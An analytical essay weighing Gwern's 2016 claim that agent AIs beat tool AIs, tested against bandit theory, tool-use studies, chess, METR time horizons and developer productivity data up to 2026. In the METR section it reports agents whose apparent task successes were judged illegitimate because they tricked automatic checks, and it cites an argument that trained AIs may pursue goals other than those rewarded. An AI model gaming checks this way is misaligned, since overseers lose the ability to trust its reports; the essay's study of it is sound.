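# Why agent AIs were expected to beat tool AIs: the 2016 argument, mechanism by mechanism, and what appeared by 2026

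## The 2016 argument and how to test it

A tool AI computes an answer or a recommendation and leaves every action to a person. An agent AI carries out actions itself and can choose each step based on the result of the last. A navigation app that displays a route is a tool, and a self-driving car that follows the same route is an agent. The distinction entered the AI safety debate in the early 2010s with a proposal to limit very capable AIs to giving advice, so that people could take the good advice and ignore the rest. In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last, because agents would be better than tools at getting things done and would also end up more intelligent.

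### Karnofsky's tool

The proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of future AI. One of his objections was that its staff assumed an advanced AI would be an agent.

He described both kinds of AI as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well. He reasoned that because almost all existing software separates the two steps, a programmer can replace the execution with a display. He thought people should by default picture even artificial general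 intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people in all areas, as a tool.

The tool works from a fixed data set D. If more data would help, it prints a suggestion about what to collect and why, and a person decides. Karnofsky allowed a few safe, pre-approved ways of fetching data, and more freedom later for steps that had proved reliable. In an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, he had sketched the calculation as a simple loop that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores that outcome, and reports the best action.

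The loop was the weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, replied for the institute that a map program cannot try every route, so it needs a rule for where to search first. On harder problems, the quality of the answer depends on how well the program searches. The program therefore already makes many choices in the first step, before anyone displays or executes anything. Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, because getting it usually takes more effort than it is worth.

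Others made the practical case for agents that same year. In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) granted that tools do well at finding routes but expected agents to be much more useful for plans that involve research and experiments. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprinted the passage, one reader listed autopilots and high-frequency trading programs and predicted that speed and capability would push people to hand over more and more. The economic half of Gwern's argument was therefore about four years old when he made it. The other half also had a forerunner in an older remark of Yudkowsky's, that an AI which only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky had quoted this remark and dismissed it as vague. Gwern's essay is largely an attempt to make it specific, using machine learning.

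### Some machine-learning terms

These systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Training means adjusting the weights. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

In pretraining, developers take a large, fixed body of text and adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The model does not choose the text, and its predictions do not change it. This setup is close to Karnofsky's fixed D.

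In reinforcement learning (RL), a system takes actions and receives rewards based on the results, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The training data depend on what the system does, so a chess program that never tries a certain opening gets no data on how well it works.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output, ordinarily without changing its weights. A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token requires computation, so a model that writes a page of reasoning before its answer uses more computation than one that answers immediately.

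### Gwern's two-part reply

The first part of the argument is economic. People want results, and advice is only a means to them. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather be at the destination without having to drive there. A person who approves each step also limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the rest becomes (a case of Amdahl's law), and that delay is a disadvantage in markets and wars. Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about hacking may slow or even stop the spread of agents in some places, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

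The second part of his argument is more surprising, and he gives it most of the space. The algorithms that learn how to act in the world can also learn which data to study, how long to compute, when to consult a database and how to design a network. A system that makes these choices well should give better answers, even if people only want answers from it. He adds that, under certain conditions, an agent should never do worse than a tool, because it can always imitate one by declining to act.

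Gwern argues that choosing helps so much mainly because a learner gains very little from most data. Another million examples of something it already predicts well change almost nothing, while one example from a region it has never seen may change a lot. He illustrates this with a robot arm that has to grip an object. A grip takes a long run of finely tuned movements, so a data set of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, and a tool with only that data would have nothing to learn from. A system that can test its best attempt, keep what worked and try again will eventually learn to grip the object.

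He concedes that such systems are harder to build, may need far more computation to train, and can use up data in learning how to choose. He even calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But he expects them to perform better in the end, by a margin that probably widens as hardware and data sets grow.

The essay sorts the choices into five levels, which map onto separate mechanisms, each a distinct reason why choosing or acting might pay.

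| Level in the essay | What the system would choose | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a computation | Which parts of an input to work on, how long to keep computing, when to consult a memory or database | Choosing how much to compute; using outside resources |
| In training | Which examples to train on next, how far to adjust the weights | Choosing training data; the size of adjustments fits better under design |
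| In data selection | Which new example to request or have labelled | Choosing training data |
| In design | The structure of the network and settings such as its number of layers | Designing AI systems |
| In the environment | What to try next in a game, an experiment or the physical world | Learning from outcomes, in training or after release |

Acting without a person in between has no level of its own. It belongs to the economic part.

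The first level is broad enough to include attention, the calculation by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention is the core of the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, so by Gwern's count every one of them makes many choices. But a model with attention can still print an answer and stop, and Karnofsky would call that a tool. Karnofsky's distinction depends on who carries out the action, while Gwern's depends on how much the system chooses. This makes the argument harder to test, because a mechanism can prove real and valuable and still be part of a system that only gives answers.

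### What belongs to 2016

Gwern's own index of his writing on the subject, the *‘AI safety’ tag*, dates the essay to 2016, but he has kept revising it. The current text has an epigraph from January 2019 in which the software engineer François Chollet predicts that automated search will replace hand-made training tricks within ten years. It has a case from YouTube that rests on a talk of May 2019, citations of papers as late as 2022, and remarks about GPT-3 and GPT-4, the language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2023. None of these can count as foresight from 2016. (One date in the essay is simply a slip: Gwern puts Karnofsky's post in May 2013, a year late.)

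The list of claims that closes the main argument seems to be an older part of the text. It is about convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the mid-2010s, and does not mention chatbots. Gwern writes that networks that adapt their computation will run faster at a given accuracy, that networks that can request particular kinds of images will learn better than those that cannot, and that networks whose structure an RL system designed will beat those that people designed by hand. Each of these comparisons can be right or wrong independently of the others.

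Karnofsky had also changed his view by then. Karnofsky (2016), published on 6 September, summarizes Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He wrote that with RL it may be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also noticed that AI researchers who discussed the risks did not use his distinction, which lowered his confidence that it mattered. He still saw some potential in tools but thought there was a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. This is a partial concession to Gwern's side, but it concerns how easily developers can build agents, whereas Gwern claims that the finished agent performs better.

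### Google Maps, the hard case

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He wrote that the program has no single quantity to maximise, so nothing would lead it to trick anybody.

Gwern disputes even this example. Many drivers follow the routes blindly, and their driving changes the traffic, sometimes for the worse, because routing each driver separately can slow everyone down. Their phones send back data on where they went. Google makes money when people use the product, so Gwern says it is "doubtless" running A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users and keeps the one that does better. He sees a system that acts on the world through its drivers, observes part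 of the result and shifts towards whatever brings in more use and advertising revenue. He calls it a "secret agent", though its makers designed it as a tool.

Gwern writes "doubtless" but cites no record of the tests, and his claim about what they optimise is a plausible inference. The effect on traffic doesn't settle much, since a printed map also changes where people drive.

Both descriptions can be true because they cover different periods. For a single request, the app computes and displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Over a year of updates, results may well feed back into the software. But if Google's staff choose which versions to compare and which to keep, the learner is the company, with the program as one part of it. Calling the program an agent would then credit it with choices that people made. By that standard, nearly all commercial software would be an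 agent, including a web shop whose owner tests two colours for the "buy" button.

### Four tests

Such disagreements have made the old dispute hard to settle. In April 2023 a forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, invited readers to score the predictions after eleven years. One reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but gave Gwern the win in the end because people were rushing to turn those models into agents. The two judgements are compatible, and neither bears on whether choosing makes a system more intelligent. The two halves of the argument still appear together in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It says that AI companies build agents because users want them and it makes business sense, and that training for effectiveness itself makes AIs behave more like agents.

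Four questions, put to one mechanism at a time, make the argument easier to check:

1. Does the system itself make the choice?
2. Did it learn from results how to choose?
3. Does this beat a fixed rule or random choice at equal cost?
4. Is it in ordinary use in leading systems?

The Google Maps example leaves open whether the system makes the choice. Learning from results matters because Gwern's argument is about systems that learn to choose, and a programmer can also write a rule for choosing by hand. The comparison at equal computation is the strictest of the four tests. A model that decides when to think longer may give better answers merely because it thinks longer on average, so the fair comparison is with a model that uses the same total computation, spread evenly. Testing for ordinary use distinguishes a mechanism that matters in practice from one that worked once in a laboratory.

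YouTube's 2019 recommendation system nearly passes the test. The older version predicted which video a viewer would watch next. The new one used REINFORCE, an RL algorithm, to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The system picked the videos, had learned how to pick them from viewers' responses, and ran on one of the largest sites in the world. In the talk that Gwern cites, its lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. Gwern gives no figures for what the two versions cost to run, so only the comparison at equal cost remains unresolved.

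In an example that fails the test, a classifier has to tell cats from dogs after training on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat. An engineer replaces them with fifty of each, and the classifier improves. Gwern would expect better data to help, but the engineer chose the data and the classifier learned nothing about choosing it. A classifier that picked its own photos would have to beat fixed rules like this even split.

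Most mechanisms will probably fall between these two cases. If a learned choice beats the fixed rule but the leading systems still don't use it, Gwern was right that the technique works better but wrong about the pressure to adopt it. If the leading systems use a mechanism that has never beaten a fixed rule with equal resources, its popularity may come from convenience, and it lends little support to the claim that agents are more intelligent.

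## Does having more choices always help?

Gwern gives what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match a tool. The agent can choose not to act when acting wouldn't help, so it does at least as well as the tool, and it does better when acting helps. The logic is sound, but it applies to the best possible agent, and developers have to work with the agents that training produces.

### The argument, premise by premise

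A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in every situation it might face. The value of a policy is how well the system does on average by following it. In these terms the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every policy open to a tool is also open to an agent, because an agent can limit itself to communicating answers.
2. The best policy in a larger set is at least as good as the best policy in any part of that set.
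3. Therefore the best agent policy is at least as good as the best tool policy.

Premise 2 is arithmetic. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, as long as the two systems are otherwise alike, the extra options add no overhead, and nobody else reacts to them. For example, a buyer with no authority to raise an offer sometimes gets a better price than one who could. The conclusion allows a tie, and Gwern notes that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent.

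Training appears nowhere in this. A trained system falls short of its best possible policy by some amount, so the agent's actual lead over the tool is:

(best agent − best tool) − (agent's shortfall − tool's shortfall)

The proof shows that the first bracket is never negative, but it doesn't limit the second. The second can grow as options are added, because the system needs data to learn what each option is good for. For example, a model given the option to think for longer can use it too much.

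Gwern addresses this with two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help. It also needs a long enough horizon, meaning enough later decisions for what it learned by exploring to make up for the losses along the way. With these conditions, the proof holds only in the long run, and how long that is depends on the problem.

### An example with two actions

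Suppose a system can repeat a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.6 each round, or try a new one. The new action gives either 0.9 every round or 0.1 every round, with equal odds, and using it once shows which.

Over one round, trying the new action is a mistake, because it pays 0.5 on average and the familiar action pays 0.6. Over two rounds, trying it first is better. The first round still averages 0.5, but in the second the system keeps the new action if it pays 0.9 and otherwise goes back to the familiar one, so that round averages 0.75. The total is 1.25, compared with 1.2 for using the familiar action twice. All of the gain comes from being able to go back, since a system that had to commit to the new action would average 0.5 a round no matter how many rounds it played.

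With worse odds the horizon has to be longer. The last column below supposes that only one new action in four pays 0.9.

| Rounds | Familiar action only | Try the new action first, even odds | Try the new action first, one-in-four odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.25 | 6.375 |

An agent might wrongly learn that the odds are even when they are really one in four. With two rounds to play, it would try the new action and average 0.975, while a tool that has only the familiar action would get 1.2. The agent would lose because it misjudged when to explore; it could have copied the tool, as the best agent policy would have done.

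Noise has a similar effect. Suppose each use of the new action yields 1 or 0, and the action is either a good one that yields 1 nine times in ten or a bad one that yields 1 one time in ten. A single use no longer shows for certain which it is. If the first use yields 1, the chance that the action is good rises to 90%, and the next use yields 0.82 on average. The two-round total drops from 1.25 to 1.21, which barely beats 1.2. More uses would give stronger evidence, but they would take more rounds.

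### Trials and slot machines

Gwern's main evidence from outside AI comes from statistics, where methods that adapt to early results often beat methods that are fixed in advance. A conventional medical trial enrols a set number of patients, and the results are analysed at the end. In a sequential trial, researchers check the results at intervals and stop once they are clear enough, often after enrolling a fraction of the patients.

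The multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, has several arms, each with an unknown average payoff. Each pull gives one noisy sample of that arm's payoff. In the version called best-arm identification, the task is to find the arm with the highest average in as few pulls as possible.

Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² pulls, so halving the gap quadruples the number of pulls needed. An adaptive method can drop a clearly bad arm early and spend its pulls on the close competitors, so the total it needs is roughly the sum of 1/Δ² over the arms. A method that pulls every arm equally often has to give each of them as many pulls as the closest competitor needs.

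Take ten arms, with one competitor 0.1 behind the best and the other eight 0.5 behind. The best arm and its close competitor need about 100 pulls each and the others about 4 each, which makes 232. Equal sampling needs about 100 for all ten, or 1,000. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

The difference can be much larger. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) describes problems with n arms where an adaptive method needs a number of samples proportional to n, while every method that samples equally needs at least about n to the power 1.98. For 1,000 arms spaced this way, the formulas give roughly 7,000 samples for the adaptive method and 870,000 for equal sampling. The paper's own method samples each remaining arm, drops those that have fallen clearly behind, and repeats with more samples until one arm is left.

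Adapting helps much less in other problems. Jamieson and colleagues found that it saves at most a factor of log n when the best arm is far ahead of all the others. In linear bandits, pulling one arm gives information about others because they share features. Until recently, it was an open question whether adaptive sampling could beat every fixed plan there by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. In *On the Power of Adaptivity for ε-Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Maiti, Xu and Jamieson (2026) constructed what they believe is the first set of arms for which it does.

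Gwern also mentions a result about queues. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues greatly reduces the longest expected delay compared with joining one at random, but checking three or more adds little. So even where choice clearly helps, most of the benefit can come from the first extra option.

He overreaches in writing that an adaptive bandit method will both lose less reward than any fixed one and be better at working out which arm is best. One of the works he cites for this, *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008), found that the two aims conflict. It proved that the lower the guaranteed limit on the reward a method gives up while sampling, the worse its final recommendation can be.

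A method that earns high reward soon stops pulling arms that look bad, so it rarely collects the data that would show it had misjudged one. As *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture* (2026) explains, earning reward means avoiding the arms that seem inferior, while finding the best arm means concentrating on its close rivals. Bubeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. In a trial on severely ill patients, every wrong treatment does harm, so results during the trial matter. A company testing face creams before launch cares only about which cream it ends up selling. When only the final choice matters, sampling every arm equally is a good benchmark over long runs, although methods built to earn reward can beat it over short and moderate ones.

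This matters for the claim that agents end up more intelligent, because an agent trained for reward doesn't automatically collect the data that would teach it the most. It needs a separate incentive to explore, or enough future rounds for the knowledge to increase its reward.

These statistical methods meet only part of the standard for Gwern's mechanisms. They pick the next arm themselves and can beat equal sampling with the same number of samples, but they follow rules that statisticians wrote rather than rules they learned. The results show that responding to data can help a great deal, but not whether a system can learn to do it well.

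### Giving language models more tools

Recent language models offer a more direct check. Developers often let a model call outside programs, such as a search engine or a calculator. These programs are also called tools, but the term is unrelated to tool AI. A longer list of tools gives the model more choices, and it can ignore any tool it doesn't need.

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about tables of data that they could answer only by calling simple functions. In one condition the model had all 100 functions, and in the other it had only those that appeared in a known solution. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120B, got 98.3% of the easy questions right with the full set and 92.0% with the smaller one. On hard questions its scores were almost the same, at 79.4% with the full set and 79.2% with the smaller one. xLAM-1B, a much smaller model, got 42.8%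 of the easy questions right with the smaller set and 11.1% with the full one.

The comparison is slightly biased toward the full set for the strongest models, because the researchers kept only questions that gpt-oss-120B or one other large model had already solved. The small models' performance collapsed by too much for this bias to matter. K and colleagues attribute the collapse to the longer input and the harder selection.

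*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews several studies in which models became less accurate as the list of tools grew or as similar tools were added. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), going from 100 to 500 scientific functions didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt. Near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, crowded out the right one.

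With strong models and a short list, the results look more like Gwern's proof. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on software problems that depended on system logs. Removing two tools for accessing team discussions and project plans did not significantly change accuracy, while removing access to the logs lowered it noticeably. With only 25 runs per condition, the test could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy from the useless tools. Still, the pattern fits Gwern's first condition, that a model has to learn to ignore useless options, which stronger models do better.

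### A generalist among specialists

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, had broad and narrow agents compete. All the agents ran on the same language model with frozen weights and differed mainly in their written instructions. At each step, the agents that judged themselves relevant entered an auction. The highest bidder acted and paid its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collected the reward for the result. The system removed bankrupt agents and added slightly altered copies of rich ones.

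In one experiment on financial research questions, each specialist agent could use one of four tools. The researchers then added a generalist that could use all four. According to the superset argument, it should have been able to match any specialist. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then dwindled to a single agent. The numbers of specialists in company filings and web search kept growing, to roughly five to eight agents.

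Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the instructions changed. The filings specialist accumulated precise rules for its own work, such as how to check the fiscal period and how to tell a company total from a division's figure. The generalist accumulated broad advice on every part of the job, such as breaking down the question, cross-checking sources, and checking that the numbers look reasonable. This made it more careful everywhere, but at any given step a specialist was usually the better bidder.

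In principle, the generalist's instructions could have included everything in the specialists' instructions, plus a note on when to use each part, so the best possible generalist would have kept up with the specialists. But the process that rewrote the instructions never produced that generalist, and the actual one lost more by falling short of it than it gained from having extra options.

The experiment is weak evidence about agents in general. Training that changed the weights might have given the generalist room for all four skills. The number of surviving copies measures profit in the auction and is a poor measure of which agents answer questions better. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the specialists got 57.0% right in their best run but averaged only 43.9%, while a single unrestricted agent got 51.9%.

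The result shows that a system with many options may do better to divide them among specialists than to give them all to one agent. It doesn't support tool AI, because the group as a whole had all four tools and acted without human approval, and the auctions had shaped which member acted when.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Even where extra choices help, it matters what the choices are about. Many of Gwern's examples are choices made while a system is being developed. A program that picks a network's number of layers, for instance, needs no access to the outside world and pursues no goal there. A critic can therefore agree that making choices makes systems more intelligent but deny that it turns them into the kind of agent Karnofsky wanted to avoid. On this view, what Gwern proves about systems that make choices does not establish the conclusion about systems that act on their own in the world.

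The objection also weakens the proof. Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents only by who carries out the action, so any gain from internal choices is also available to a tool in his sense and can't count as an advantage of agents.

The best reply is that there is no sharp line between the two meanings. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing its situation, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing these things without outside control. They argue that inquiry is a form of agency, and that agency is also a form of inquiry because every action is an experiment whose outcome can contradict what the system expected.

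A learner that picks examples from a stored collection, which can save people some labelling, has to judge which ones it would learn most from. It can use the same judgement to ask a person for a new label, search the web or run an experiment. Each step gives it better information and lets it act on more of its environment. Gwern likewise argues that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He sees many layers between them, and the more of these a system can model and control, the more it can do. So a developer who only wants better answers has a reason to give the system access to one more layer.

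An AI may acquire goals in the same way. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that an AI has to pursue some targets robustly to perform well, but that these may not be the targets its training rewarded. Its example is human evolution, which favoured people who had more children but produced people who invented birth control.

The reply shows a tendency toward more agency, but a system can stop partway. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as an example of learning through action, and its play improved as its developers removed human input. AlphaZero learned as an agent, but its only actions were moves on a simulated board, so it could not affect the outside world, and a player can use the finished program as a tool that suggests the next move.

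That separation works because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects or customers' response to a price that well, so a system needs real-world results to learn about them. A tool can still get those results if people run the experiments and report back, as Karnofsky proposed, but then it learns only as fast as they work.

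## Acting without waiting for a person

The simplest mechanism in Gwern's argument is that an agent saves time because nobody has to read a tool's advice, judge it and act on it. The agent would have this advantage even if it did exactly what the tool recommends.

### What waiting costs

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, puts a number on how much a human step holds back the whole process. Suppose a share p of the original time goes to steps that become s times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. Then:

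speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a coding task takes ten hours, five for writing and five for human review. An AI that writes ten times as fast cuts the writing to half an hour, so the task takes 5.5 hours. If review took only one of the original ten hours, the same AI would cut the total to 1.9 hours.

| Review's share of the original time | Writing 10 times faster | Instant writing | Writing 10 times faster, no review |
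|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times faster | 2 times | 20 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 times faster | 10 times | 11 times |

The better the AI gets, the more there is to gain from removing the person. At the old writing speed, dropping the five-hour review would halve the time for the task. Once the AI writes ten times as fast, dropping it cuts the time from 5.5 hours to half an hour, which is an elevenfold gain. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, where an overseer who accounts for half the delay keeps the algorithm from ever running more than twice as fast. (He also says that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. By the formula it is 11%.)

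The formula covers a single task from start to finish, and few jobs depend on speed as much as trading does. In other jobs, a person can start several agents and review one result while the others run. Review time then limits the number of tasks, since someone who spends an hour on each review gets through eight a day however many agents are running. Researchers at OpenAI work somewhat like this. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) described them using coding agents all day, often in concurrent sessions, while people still set priorities and judged results. The company counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean that research goes three times as fast. Time that an agent spends on a bad idea is counted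 too.

### From help to hindrance in chess

In advanced chess, a human player can consult a chess program during the game. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters were winning by letting several programs propose moves and choosing among them. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and people contributed little beyond preparing openings.

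Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who promoted the format, supports the first half of this story in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). In 1998 he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played with computers and drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for working with the programs.

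Gwern's date for when people became mainly a liability to chess programs looks too early. Kevin Kelly wrote in *Wired* in 2014 that mixed teams of people and programs won 53 games at that year's Freestyle Battle tournament, while programs on their own won 42. Mixed teams could run several programs at once, so the count doesn't isolate the value of a human picking moves, but the result seems unlikely if people had already been mainly a liability for seven years. Programs are now so much stronger than any human player that Gwern is probably right about the order of events, even if the change took longer than Gwern suggests.

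Chess is also better suited than most work to handing control to a program, because the program has the whole position and a human partner rarely has any relevant information that it lacks. Gwern's other example, airliners, is less clear. He notes that human error now causes most accidents, but accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented. He says only that it's unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer.

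### How long a task an agent can finish

Removing the person helps only if the agent can finish the job. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon, which uses the time a human expert needs for a task as the measure of its difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

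In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because it had solved nearly every task in METR's collection. METR published a harder set in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

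The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In the January 2026 version of the collection, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

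A 50% success rate is also too low for most unsupervised work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates of the task length that the best public models could handle in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success but about 1.5 hours at 80%. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Someone has to look at an agent's work to find out whether it did the job or tricked the automatic check.

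Real assignments are harder than test tasks. OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Faisal gives Naam's real-work estimates as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If some of the assignments were impossible for anyone, these estimates are too low, but that would hardly explain a gap this large.

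### What happened to software developers

The best-known trial of AI help for programmers found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial, which gave METR's first controlled results. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

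The trial is weak evidence about agents that work alone. The developers mostly used AI inside a code editor, prompted it, waited, checked the result, and accepted less than 44% of what it generated. Amdahl's law assumes that the human part takes as long as before, but here the AI made it longer. This slightly supports Gwern's argument, because checking every suggestion from an adviser can take more time than the suggestions save.

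METR repeated the trial with newer tools later in 2025. The estimates leaned towards a speed-up, but many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the study probably missed the work where AI helped most. A pilot in November 2026, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot did not test how either model compares with no AI.

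Company figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September (Infobae, "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", October 2026). Code per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level. But if writing code once took half of an engineer's time, even instant code would only double the engineer's speed, and the rest of the increase would be extra code of unknown value. In a survey cited in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold coding speed-up. Such self-reports deserve some doubt because developers in the 2025 trial were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

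The filing also describes engineers as still directing and reviewing the work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how closely users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users can approve its actions one at a time or approve all of them in advance. New users gave blanket approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for hundreds of sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to letting the agent proceed and stepping in when something looks wrong.

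### The agents that did not catch on

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents might join the workforce that year. A colleague gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of tasks for them. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport found in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that nothing comparable to the coding agents had appeared for other types of work. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website.

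AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agreed that general-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025. But by September, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Both kinds of product acted on their own, so autonomy alone didn't win customers.

Software has two advantages that explain much of the difference. Programs often come with automatic tests, which give an agent quick feedback as it works and provide the rewards for the reinforcement learning behind much of its skill. Programmers also keep old versions, so they can usually undo a bad change before it reaches anyone. By contrast, a wrong hotel booking may cost money, and the agent may get no sign that it was wrong.

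By late 2026 agents had improved a great deal, but they were still weak at work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent model was borderline above METR's bar, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met its standard for an employee.

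### Reasons to keep the person

Small errors add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. That is a reason to keep a reviewer, but an agent could also do without one by catching its own mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of them, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and its chance of getting through all 100 steps rises to about 90%.

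METR's results suggest that this model is too simple. If agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. In METR's early 2026 estimates, it was eight times as long. A likely reason is that agents find some tasks easy and can't do others at all, whatever their length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Someone who could identify these tasks in advance could let the agent work alone on the ones it can do and keep the ones it can't for people.

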